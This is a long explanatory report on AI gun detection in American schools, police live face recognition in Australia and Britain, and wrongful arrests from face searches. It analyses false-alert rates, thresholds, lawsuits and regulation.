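Omnilert blamed the software's mistake on the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen held it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. But Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of his hand, which held an "unidentified item" near his hip or pocket. Allen remembers putting the packet away about 20 minutes before the police came, and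 they arrived 19 minutes after the alert, so the camera may have filmed him putting it away.

Omnilert's staff then forwarded the picture within seconds. A company spokesperson said it closely resembled a gun, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. Outsiders can't check this because the company declined to share the picture, citing its privacy policy, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County schools to retrain staff after AI gun-detection system flub*. When the police showed Allen the picture, he thought it looked like a bag of chips. According to the complaint, the three officials who cancelled the alert thought so too.

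Omnilert's reviewers have little reason to be strict. The company says it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. A wrong approval does no harm if the school catches the mistake, but approval makes an alert more convincing to everyone who receives it, because a person has apparently already checked it.

The cancellation was quick and correct, but it didn't remove the alert from anyone's phone. The inspector found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to the Baltimore Banner. The district says most staff get such messages only "for awareness purposes". The principal opened the link in her text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector found that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the cancellation, which arrived as a separate text.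 The principal said she noticed it only after she had tried to contact safety staff and spoken to the police.

In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says instead that she overrode the cancellation. The remedy depends on which account is right. If she missed the message, an app that shows an alert's current status would probably have stopped her. If she saw it, the district needed a rule about who may overrule a cancellation.

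The police had less excuse, because one of their own sergeants had helped cancel the alert. But the school day was over, so the school's officer phoned the local precinct, which didn't learn from the call that the alert had been cancelled. The principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica. Six minutes later the first officer arrived, responding to a report that left out this doubt and described a suspicious person with a weapon.

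The students also allege that the officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. One officer later thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem", according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*.

### What the inquiry and the lawsuit say

Omnilert and the school superintendent both said at first that the system had worked as intended. That is defensible if "the system" means software that flags doubtful objects and leaves the decision to people, but harder to defend if it means the whole process, in which a cancelled alert could still bring armed officers to a school. After the students sued, Omnilert apologised for what they had gone through and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

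The inspector recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing text messages with Omnilert's app and training staff twice a year. The district said it had trained administrators before switching the software on, but the inspector couldn't confirm this because nobody produced attendance logs. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its staff in November 2025. That month another false alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county, where they searched and found no weapon, according to Hoodline (2025), citing WBAL-TV.

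Allen and his three friends are Black, and the inspector had received complaints that the software targeted students of colour. The inspector found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at moving objects and does not consider race or gender. That rules out direct use of race, but the software could still make more mistakes about some people than others, for instance if the outline of a small object is harder to see against darker skin. Comparing false alert rates between groups of students would test for this. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software can answer.

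The students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and a court order that stops the county's schools from using this or comparable software until they have proper procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations. In *Omnilert*, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the students' lawyers recommend that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system, and that dispatchers tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. Either change could have helped at Kenwood, where police were dispatched 15 minutes after the alert was cancelled.

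### Why nearly every alert is false

Baltimore County's staff have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police, according to the inspector. The New Republic describes the rest as false positives. The share of alerts that showed a real gun may be far below 1%, because staff also call the police about harmless objects. A system from ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, put a school into lockdown over a clarinet, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*.

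As with morphed passport photographs, real cases are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. The inspector counted 9,500 cameras in the district. If one minute of footage from one camera counts as one view, a ten-hour day contains 9,500 × 600 = 5.7 million views. If the detector wrongly reports a gun in one of every 475,000 views, it produces 12 false alerts a day, matching Engel's figure for Baltimore County, and 2,160 in a 180-day school year.

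Now suppose that a gun is visible to a camera in ten views a year, and that the detector catches 90% of them. The share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{sG}{sG + fN} = \frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.9 \times 10 + 2{,}160} \approx 0.4\%.$$

Here $s$ is the share of visible guns that the detector catches, $G$ the number of views with a gun, $f$ the false alert rate per view and $N$ the number of views without a gun. About one alert in 241 is real. If a gun is visible only once a year, about one alert in 2,400 is real. For half the alerts to be real in the first case, the detector would have to make 1/240 as many false alerts.

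*Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) describes the 90% confidence on the Kenwood alert as a 90% probability that there was a gun on campus. If that were correct, nine in ten alerts with this score would show a gun. Since at most 1% of all alerts are real, this would be possible only if no more than about one alert in 90 had such a score.

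Human review can make the number of alerts manageable, but every extra recipient adds a small risk. Suppose that twelve people besides the reviewers receive each alert, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of calling the police after somebody has cancelled it. With 2,160 false alerts a year, this would still lead to two or three unnecessary calls. Halving the number of recipients would halve the number of calls, but it would also leave fewer people to respond if the reviewers were slow to see an alert about a real gun.

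If reviewers correctly dismiss more than 99 out of 100 alerts, they get little practice at recognising a real weapon. As they get faster at clearing false alarms such as crisp packets, they may also become more likely to dismiss a pistol.

### What a lower threshold costs

A district worried about missed guns can lower the confidence threshold. The next table continues the example of ten visible guns a year, with invented figures for three thresholds.

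| Threshold | Visible guns caught | False alerts a year | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 540 | 1 in 78 |
| Medium | 90% | 2,160 | 1 in 241 |
| Low | 97% | 10,800 | 1 in 1,114 |

Moving from the medium to the low threshold catches seven more guns in ten years but produces 86,400 more false alerts. Whether that is worth it depends on what happens after an alert. If a trained person glances at the picture and deletes it, a false alert takes up a few seconds. If one in a thousand false alerts brings officers with drawn guns, the extra alerts lead to about 86 such encounters over the ten years.

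### The gun at Antioch

Nashville's school board approved a $1 million contract with Omnilert and an installer, System Integrations, in 2023. After the shooting, Omnilert and the district explained the missed gun differently. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told NBC News that the software had not failed to recognise the gun, because its location meant it was not visible. A district spokesperson said the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read", according to the complaint described in NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*.

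The difference affects what to buy next. More or sharper cameras might have caught the gun if it was in view but too far away. If it was hidden, no detector that relies on ordinary pictures could have found it, whatever its threshold.

A vendor's accuracy figure also depends on whether it counts hidden guns. Suppose students bring ten guns into schools and eight of them stay in a bag or under clothing. A detector that catches 90% of visible guns finds 1.8 of the ten on average, or 18%. Both percentages are correct, but a parent who hears "90%" will probably think it means 90% of all guns brought into schools.

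Antonyous Henin, a student whose arm was grazed by a bullet, sued both companies on 1 May 2026. He alleges that Omnilert knew, or should have known, that camera placement, distance, angle and lighting limited its system, according to NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*. He also alleges that after the shooting Omnilert removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added a warning about false alerts. These changes suggest that a school which bought the software in 2023 read a more confident description than a school would read now, but they don't prove that the earlier claims were false, because companies often reword their marketing after an accident.

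An attacker would gain little from adversarial patterns here. Gun detectors are probably vulnerable to optimised patches, as person detectors are, since both are object detectors. But someone who keeps a gun out of sight until the last moment evades the camera without knowing anything about the model. The false alerts also happen without an attacker. Making the network more robust against optimised patterns would not have prevented the failure at Antioch, if Fraser's account is right, and there is little reason to expect it would have helped at Kenwood.

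Supporters reply that a warning even seconds before the first shot could save lives. That is plausible when someone carries a visible gun across a car park, but less so when the gun appears only moments before the shooting. Checking an alert also takes time. Officials at Kenwood took one to two minutes, which was fast, but a shooting can be over by then. David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, told Ars Technica he had never seen one where people weren't notified, and that the money could have paid for a counsellor.

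### Scanners at the door

Within days of the shooting, Nashville installed walk-through scanners from another company, Evolv, at Antioch. The scanners use electromagnetic sensors instead of cameras, so they can in principle detect a gun inside a bag. The district later approved weapon scanners for all its high schools.

In November 2024, two months before the shooting, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, had accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless belongings. One of the FTC's examples was a seven-inch knife that the scanners missed at a school in October 2022 and that someone then used to stab a student. Evolv settled the case, so no court decided whether the FTC was right. The settlement prohibits misleading claims about the scanners' accuracy and gave some schools the chance to cancel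 their contracts.

Baltimore's city schools, which are separate from the county's, signed a $5.5 million deal with Evolv, according to Parker and Pryce of The Baltimore Sun. The local radio station WCBM, citing district figures, reports that about 14,000 people walked through the entrance scanners each morning in a pilot and about 30% set off an alert, mostly because of things like glasses cases, laptops and water bottles. If staff spent 30 seconds on each of those 4,200 or so alerts, the checks would take about 35 hours of staff time each morning before lessons began.

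The scanners found no guns in the previous school year and one BB gun in the year of the report. These counts can't show whether nobody brought a gun, the scanners deterred those who would have, or somebody carried one through unnoticed.

### What a buyer can check

Schools can easily measure false alerts because they get so many. The inspector's figures, the best independent data from these cases, come from an investigation that began only after complaints about the software. Omnilert has claimed that its software distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects. That claim is of little use unless the company also states how many false alerts a camera produces in a day.

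Missed guns are much harder to count because real ones are so rare. A district can test the software by having officials carry replica guns past the cameras on a day without students. If the software finds 30 out of 30 replicas, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. The result also applies only to the distances, light and camera positions in the test, and to guns in plain view.

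The Baltimore Banner reports that the county's contract costs $2.6 million over three years and ends in 2027, but its articles mention no promised detection rate. Before signing, a school board could ask for one, along with a limit on false alerts and the right to publish both figures. It could also insist on keeping the pictures that triggered disputed alerts, so that the vendor's privacy policy doesn't stop parents from seeing why the police came.

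## Live face recognition in the street

A live face recognition system compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist and alerts nearby police officers when it finds a match. Like a school's gun detector, it relies on people to check each alert, but these officers are already at the scene and may have only seconds before the person walks away. Police in London and Western Australia publish how often their systems flag the wrong person, but it is much less clear how often the systems miss someone on the watchlist.

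### From camera to officer

In Western Australia Police Force's five-month trial of live face recognition, which ended on 31 October 2026, a superintendent or more senior officer had to approve each deployment, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The officer first had to consider whether the deployment was necessary and proportionate, why the location was suitable and which kinds of people to put on the watchlist. The list could include people with outstanding warrants, suspects in serious crimes, missing people and people who might harm themselves. It held about 4,000 people when the trial began, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*.

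Officers then parked a marked van with signs around it. The software compared each face in view with the watchlist. If no score reached the threshold, the software blurred the face on the operator's screen and deleted the template. If a score did, officers looked at the two pictures, the similarity score and conditions such as lighting, and decided whether to approach the person. The force says an alert alone is not grounds for an arrest or any other use of police powers.

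British forces work in much the same way. They compile a watchlist before each deployment and typically discard it afterwards, according to LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*. A long watchlist produces more false alerts. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police used a list of half a million custody images and got 173 true alerts and 2,297 false ones, as ZDNet's *Facial recognition system had 7 percent hit rate at 2017 Champions League* reports. The force also blamed poor pictures from other agencies and an old algorithm. NEC, which supplied the software, said it normally advised limiting such lists to tens of thousands of people or fewer.

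### One trial, two error rates

Western Australia's police published results during the trial and at the end. The interim figures below come from Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*.

| | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| False alerts | 8 | 9 |
| False alerts as a share of faces scanned | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
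| False alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| Arrests | 79 | 122 |

The police publicised the share of scanned faces that set off a false alert, which was about 1 in 153,000. This is the relevant figure for a passer-by who isn't on the list, since it is her chance of setting off a false alert each time she walks past. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong, which was about 1 time in 32. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* recommends that police publish both figures.

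As with gun alerts in schools, most face recognition alerts can be false when real cases are rare. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026 and got one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. That is a false alert for at most 0.0002% of faces scanned, less than a third of the Western Australian rate, but 100% of alerts were false. A force could truthfully use the first figure to describe the result as nearly perfect, or the second to describe it as a complete failure, though one alert is too few to estimate either rate well.

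A false match rate is measured per comparison between two faces, so neither figure is one, although Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* calls the 0.00065% a false match rate. If the watchlist stayed at about 4,000 people, the system made about 5.5 billion comparisons, and its nine false alerts amount to one per 610 million comparisons or so. With the same accuracy per comparison, a watchlist of 400,000 would have produced about 900 false alerts.

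Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia objects to the police's rate for a different reason. He argues that the error rate will be known only once the 122 people arrested have been to court, and that it would be 50% if half of them were not convicted, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). That figure would not measure how often the camera misidentifies people, since a court can acquit somebody whom the camera identified correctly. Convictions do matter for judging whether the arrests justified the scanning.

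The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that each of the nine false alerts led to a conversation with the person and none led to an arrest. If so, the officers' comparison of the two pictures did not prevent any of the nine stops, and police discovered each mistake only after questioning an innocent person.

### London's false alerts

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. The scans led to 962 arrests and ten false alerts, according to the Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). These figures are from the latest annual report, as the Met had not published a 2026 edition by early November, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. False alerts made up 0.0003% of faces scanned, about half the Western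 Australian rate. If each arrest followed a separate alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false.

Eight of the ten false alerts concerned people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The Met called the sample very small and said that any demographic imbalance was "not statistically significant", according to BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether that is right depends on how many of the people who walked past were Black. Suppose 30% were, and that false alerts are independent and equally likely for everyone. The chance that at least eight of ten would concern Black people is then

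$$\sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.3^k\, 0.7^{10-k} \approx 0.0016,$$

or about 1 in 600. The chance rises above 5%, the usual limit for statistical significance, only if about half of the passers-by were Black. On this simple test, the small sample alone doesn't explain the imbalance.

The makeup of the watchlist could cause this imbalance even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone. Face recognition is more likely to confuse strangers of the same ethnicity, so a watchlist with a large share of Black people produces more false alerts about Black passers-by. In that case a better algorithm would reduce the number of false alerts but not the imbalance, which would depend on whom the police put on the list and where they park the van.

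The threshold also affects how unevenly false alerts fall on different demographic groups. The Met commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test NEC's software, and the results were published in 2023. At thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58, false alerts were more common and their rates differed somewhat between groups. At 0.6 or higher, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* (2025). South Wales Police now use a threshold of 0.64.

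A strict threshold reduces false alerts for everyone, but so few remain that a test can hardly detect a difference between groups. If a test produces only two false alerts, and both involve members of a group that makes up a third of the volunteers, this would happen by chance one time in nine. The laboratory's finding is therefore good evidence against thresholds below 0.6, but much weaker evidence that the system treats everyone equally above 0.6.

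### The stop at London Bridge

In February 2024, before the period the Met's annual report covers, Shaun Thompson walked past a camera van near London Bridge station. Thompson is a Black community worker who volunteered with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from knife crime. Officers told him he was wanted, held him for 20 to 30 minutes and asked for his fingerprints. They let him go after he showed them a copy of his passport.

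The system misidentified Thompson, the officers believed the match, and he had to prove who he was. Someone without a picture of their passport would have found that harder. Police statistics count a stop like his as one false alert and no arrest, so even if no false alert led to an arrest, many people could still have been stopped for half an hour as he was.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in the High Court. They argued that it gave officers too much freedom to choose where to put the cameras and whom to look for, and that it violated the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly. The court heard the case in January 2026 and later ruled for the Met. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said the judgment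 confirmed that the force was acting lawfully. Whether the policy was lawful is a separate question from whether the system had identified Thompson correctly.

### Rite Aid's shops

Shops use live face recognition too, usually to keep out people they suspect of theft. The best-documented failure was at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used the technology in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of causing thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers around, searched them or accused them of shoplifting in front of others. In one shop, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

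According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid's system once produced more than 900 alerts for a single person within five days, at more than 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. Nobody could have visited all those shops in that time, so even a brief review would have shown that the alerts were wrong, but the FTC says Rite Aid did not regularly check how often its alerts were false. The FTC also says that staff put blurred pictures on the watchlist and that false matches were more common in areas with large Black or Asian populations.

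Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement that banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Its customers had less protection than people who walk past a police van, because Rite Aid didn't tell them about the cameras and the shop employees who checked the alerts had little training in comparing faces.

### Face scans by phone

In the United States, officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection have used an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people they stop and compare the photos with government databases. The officer chooses whom to scan, so most passers-by are not scanned. But the gallery of images the app searches is far larger than a watchlist. The news site 404 Media put it at about 200 million images in 2025.

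If the false match rate is one in 100 million per comparison, someone who isn't in a gallery of 200 million has about an 86% chance of at least one false match, compared with 0.004% for a watchlist of 4,000. Some algorithms adjust their scores to the size of the gallery, so the real gap may be smaller. Even so, the accuracy record of camera vans is poor evidence of how accurate a phone search is.

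404 Media reported in January 2026 that the app had given two different names for a woman whom officers detained in Oregon. A Customs and Border Protection official testified that both were wrong. An officer who scans someone only once couldn't notice an error by comparing results. The case doesn't show how often the app is wrong, which would require knowing the outcomes of all the other scans.

A false match does the most harm when officers trust it over other evidence. The senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee said in 2025 that ICE officials had told his office they treated a match as "definitive", and that officers could disregard a birth certificate showing American citizenship. An officer following that rule might also have disregarded Thompson's passport.

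The Met began a more limited trial of face searches by phone in November 2026. UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* reports that 100 trained officers can compare a photograph of a person with the force's custody pictures. On the street, they may do this only if they believe the person has committed a recordable offence, can't establish who the person is, and suspect them of refusing to give their name or giving a false one. They may also do it after an arrest or detention. Officers have to try other reasonable methods first, and the software returns a match only above a threshold.

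### What a wanted person can do

People who try to fool a police camera usually want to avoid being recognized. Impersonating someone on the watchlist could set off a false alert, which would only bring officers to the impersonator. Dodging recognition is also easier than impersonation, as the eyeglass experiments showed.

The published figures also leave out the wanted people the system misses, because it deletes their templates as it does for everyone else and the police don't learn of the mistake. The Western Australian trial produced 283 correct alerts. The system would have missed about 31 listed people if it recognised 90% of those who walked past, and 283 if it recognised half. In both cases the police would have reported nine false alerts and an error rate of 0.00065%.

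Testers can measure misses only if they know who is walking past. The National Physical Laboratory ran such a test with volunteers, and the system recognised 89% of them at a threshold of 0.6. The volunteers weren't trying to hide, so the 11% miss rate is for people who behave normally. The miss rate should be at least as high at a threshold of 0.64.

A wanted person can do better than that without an optimised pattern. A scarf, a cap and a lowered head remove information that every network needs, whereas a pattern works best against a known network. In 2020, NIST tested 89 algorithms on one-to-one comparisons with digitally added face masks. The best algorithms failed to match about 5% of masked faces, compared with 0.3% without masks, and some otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50%. Those algorithms were built before the pandemic and developers have since improved them, so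 the figures overstate what an ordinary mask would do now.

Covering the face can attract the attention of officers beside the camera van. In Romford, east London, in 2019, police stopped a man who had pulled his top up over his chin near a van, and fined him £90 after an argument. A scarf or mask stands out much less on a cold day or during a flu outbreak. Patterned glasses might look less suspicious than a covered face, but nobody has shown that they work against NEC's software in the street.

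The simplest way to avoid recognition is to take another street. Western Australia's police announced deployments online and put up signs, and British Transport Police offer other routes to people who don't want to be scanned. These measures give the public some choice, but they also warn wanted people. Judging by the number of arrests, many wanted people seem not to notice the signs or not to care. Those who avoid the cameras may be the more careful criminals, which would make the system least useful against some of the people the police most want to find.

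A police force could test how well its system recognises people with partly covered faces by putting volunteers' pictures on the watchlist and having the volunteers walk past the cameras in caps, scarves, glasses and masks. No force appears to have published such a test. Without one, a fall in alerts could mean that fewer wanted people are passing the cameras or that more of them have learned to cover their faces.

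### What the police gain

The arrests give police a strong argument for live face recognition. Western Australian officers arrested a 78-year-old man who had failed to appear in court over child sex offences, and a woman whose arrest warrant had been outstanding for 426 days. More than a quarter of the Met's 962 arrests concerned violence against women and girls, including suspected rape and strangulation. By November 2026 the Met said it had made more than 3,000 arrests since 2024, and that over 2,000 of those people had since appeared in court.

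Some of these people would have been caught anyway. Measuring the benefit would require comparing the arrests with what the same officers could have achieved in the same hours, but the British government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live face recognition. South Wales Police spent more than £3.5 million on face recognition over seven years and made 93 arrests with it, or about £38,000 per arrest, though nearly a third of the money was spent in the first year. The six-month trial at London's railway stations cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time, and no alert led to an arrest.

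*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), from Britain's Home Office, also cites crime figures. The Met used fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026 and made 173 arrests. Overall crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, and offences linked to violence against women and girls were 21% lower. But comparing one area with its own past can't separate the effect of the cameras from that of extra officers, a general fall in crime or offenders moving elsewhere. A comparison with similar areas without cameras would be more convincing.

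Many correct alerts don't lead to an arrest. Half of the 292 alerts in Western Australia were for registered sex offenders, whom officers then spoke to. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, a street festival in London, the Met stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking the conditions imposed on them. Supporters see the other 79 stops as useful supervision of dangerous people. Those who think police should stop people only on suspicion of a new offence will see these stops as a harm, even though the system identified everyone correctly.

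### The objection to scanning everyone

Some critics object to the scanning itself, however accurate it is. Sarah Schwartz of the Human Rights Law Centre in Australia doubts that scanning more than a million people is proportionate, and is particularly concerned about its use at protests. People may stay away from a protest because of the cameras, even if the cameras never flag anyone wrongly.

Blanch replies that live face recognition intrudes less than ordinary security cameras because it blurs the faces of people who aren't on the list and stores nothing about them. Dali Kaafar, a cybersecurity professor at Macquarie University, calls the comparison misleading because ordinary cameras don't try to identify anybody. The state's privacy regulator, OIC WA (2026), says that even a very brief scan counts as collecting sensitive personal information, so legal duties apply.

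Deletion is a valuable safeguard because it limits what a later government or a thief could do with the data, but it doesn't prevent the police from adding more people to the next watchlist. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for British police, wants a national watchlist of serious offenders so that a team outside a London football ground could also look for people wanted in Manchester. He says it would be disproportionate to include wanted people from everywhere, but people decide how far to extend the list, and the software could search a longer one just as easily.

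The total of 1.38 million scans is often easier to misread than the error rates, because someone who passes a camera twice a day counts twice. Biometric Update compares the total with 45% of Western Australia's population, but the number of different people scanned is unknown because the system deletes the templates that could have shown it.

### The European Union's limits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, except when strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to find suspects in serious crimes on a fixed list, such as murder, rape and armed robbery,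 if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, national law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must authorise it in advance. In an urgent case, the police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of people they are specifically looking for. As Eurasia Review notes, the Act also forbids any decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

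These rules have applied since February 2025. A general watchlist like the one in Western Australia would not comply with them. The woman whose warrant had been outstanding for 426 days was charged with stealing and breaching bail. Neither is on the list of serious crimes, so the Act would have barred the police from looking for her this way, regardless of the camera's accuracy.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that at least two competent people separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border and immigration work. The benefit of the second check depends on how independent the two people's errors are. If each wrongly accepts 30% of lookalikes and their errors are independent, both accept only 9%. If both accept the same lookalikes, the figure stays at 30%.

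Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It names adversarial examples and poisoned training data among the attacks that technical measures must address "where appropriate". It doesn't set a maximum miss rate under attack, so a supplier could test its product against printed glasses and say little about scarves, which are the more likely disguise in the street.

Articles 14 and 15 were due to apply to face recognition from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The ban in Article 5 still applies.

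### Britain's planned law

British police must follow data protection, equality and human rights law when they use face recognition, but no single statute covers it. The Home Office calls the current rules a patchwork. On 4 November 2026 it announced a law requiring police to use face recognition proportionately and on the basis of intelligence, and to deploy cameras only where they believe wanted people could be present. This test is looser than the EU's list of serious crimes, because wanted people could be present on almost any busy street.

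A new independent body would monitor compliance. If a force persistently broke the rules, the body could seek a court injunction to stop it using the technology. Police would also have to use software that independent testers had examined for bias by age, gender and race. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the framework would also cover other public bodies and similar technologies.

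None of this was law when William Webster responded to the plans on 17 November. As Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, he currently oversees how police use these technologies. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the direction of the plans but was still waiting for the government to bring the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. He asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, which rules would be in the statute and which only in a code of practice, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. He had also seen police forces deploy the cameras in different ways.

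Big Brother Watch considers codes of practice inadequate because breaking one may have few legal consequences, and wants the government to stop expanding use of the technology until safeguards are in place. The expansion is already under way, with £11 million to triple the number of camera vans in England and Wales. The government replies that existing law already applies and that the benefits are clear. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, audited the Met's data protection arrangements for live face recognition. It rated them "reasonable" but made 11 recommendations and found that officers' training was not being refreshed, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

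Shops would get a separate code. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, wants it to be mandatory, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*. The shops that followed a voluntary code would mostly be those that were already careful. If a chain behaved like Rite Aid, its customers would need a regulator who could inspect its alerts, because they can't tell why a guard is following them.

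## Police face searches and wrongful arrests

Police use live face recognition to find people they have already named. Detectives also use face recognition to identify strangers in stored pictures, such as stills from a shop's security camera. Unlike an officer beside a camera van, they have days or months to check the result. Even so, American police have repeatedly arrested people who were hundreds of miles away when the crime took place.

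### From a restaurant monitor to a warrant

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Nine months later, a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the town. The fullest account of what happened in between is the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in Dillon's lawsuit against the police, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, but it gives only his side. Orlando Weekly reports that Jacksonville Beach does not comment on pending litigation.

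The picture was poor because an officer had used his phone to photograph a monitor playing the restaurant's security footage, and the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator sent pictures to other agencies in a bulletin. The ACLU believes they were these phone photographs, although the police had the footage itself.

A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the pictures through a face recognition program. According to the investigator's notes, the sergeant reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". The ACLU believes he did not mention how many other people the program had returned, how they had scored or how bad the pictures were.

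The investigator phoned Dillon, who denied everything and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Dillon then called two police departments to ask about the conversation, and staff at both told him it sounded like a hoax or a scam.

In January 2024, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure. She had been busy that night and hadn't heard everything the man said to the girl, but she knew him as a regular customer. Nobody showed the girl any photographs.

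The police also searched licence plate records and found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. This is weak evidence of innocence, since he could have travelled another way. The manager's remark about a regular customer is much stronger evidence, because a man who lives 300 miles away is unlikely to eat regularly at that McDonald's.

After six months with no recorded work on the case, the investigator applied for an arrest warrant. According to the ACLU, the application cited the 93% match and the manager's choice but left out the phone call, the plate search, the distance and the fact that the man was a regular. A judge signed the warrant. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

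Detectives had other ways to find the culprit. He didn't order at the counter, so the ACLU thinks he probably used the restaurant's app, which would have linked the order to a phone number, email address or payment method. Footage from an earlier visit might also have shown him more clearly.

### Somebody always ranks first

A search that ranks the gallery by similarity score always puts someone at the top. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, the top result is the innocent person whose face the software scores as most similar to the culprit's.

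In a large gallery, that person can look very much like him. Florida's shared system, FACESNXT, holds about 15 million police mugshots and 25 million driving licence photos, according to WLRN's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026). The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs it, and 221 agencies can search it, up from at least 196 in 2022. The ACLU does not say whether the sergeant searched for Dillon in FACESNXT or another system.

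The gallery formula shows how searching 40 million images affects a false match rate. The table assumes that the culprit is not in the gallery and that comparisons are independent.

| False match rate per comparison | Average number of false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 | 1,200 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 40 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.4 | 33% |
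| 1 in 1 billion | 0.04 | 4% |

The first row uses the rate at which NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold to compare demographic groups. Most pairs of people in a state's licence database are less alike than the pairs NIST tests, so a real search at that threshold would return fewer than 1,200 strangers. The gallery also holds several pictures of some people, and not every algorithm follows the formula. Still, a threshold that works well for checking one traveller's passport would be far too loose for a search of Florida's drivers.

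A grainy still makes a wrong match more likely by lowering the culprit's own score. Suppose he would score 0.9 with a sharp picture, and the best-scoring stranger would score 0.7. If blur and shadow cut his score to 0.6, he ranks below that stranger and perhaps dozens of others. The ACLU notes that the true match may be far down the list, which in some systems runs to hundreds of faces.

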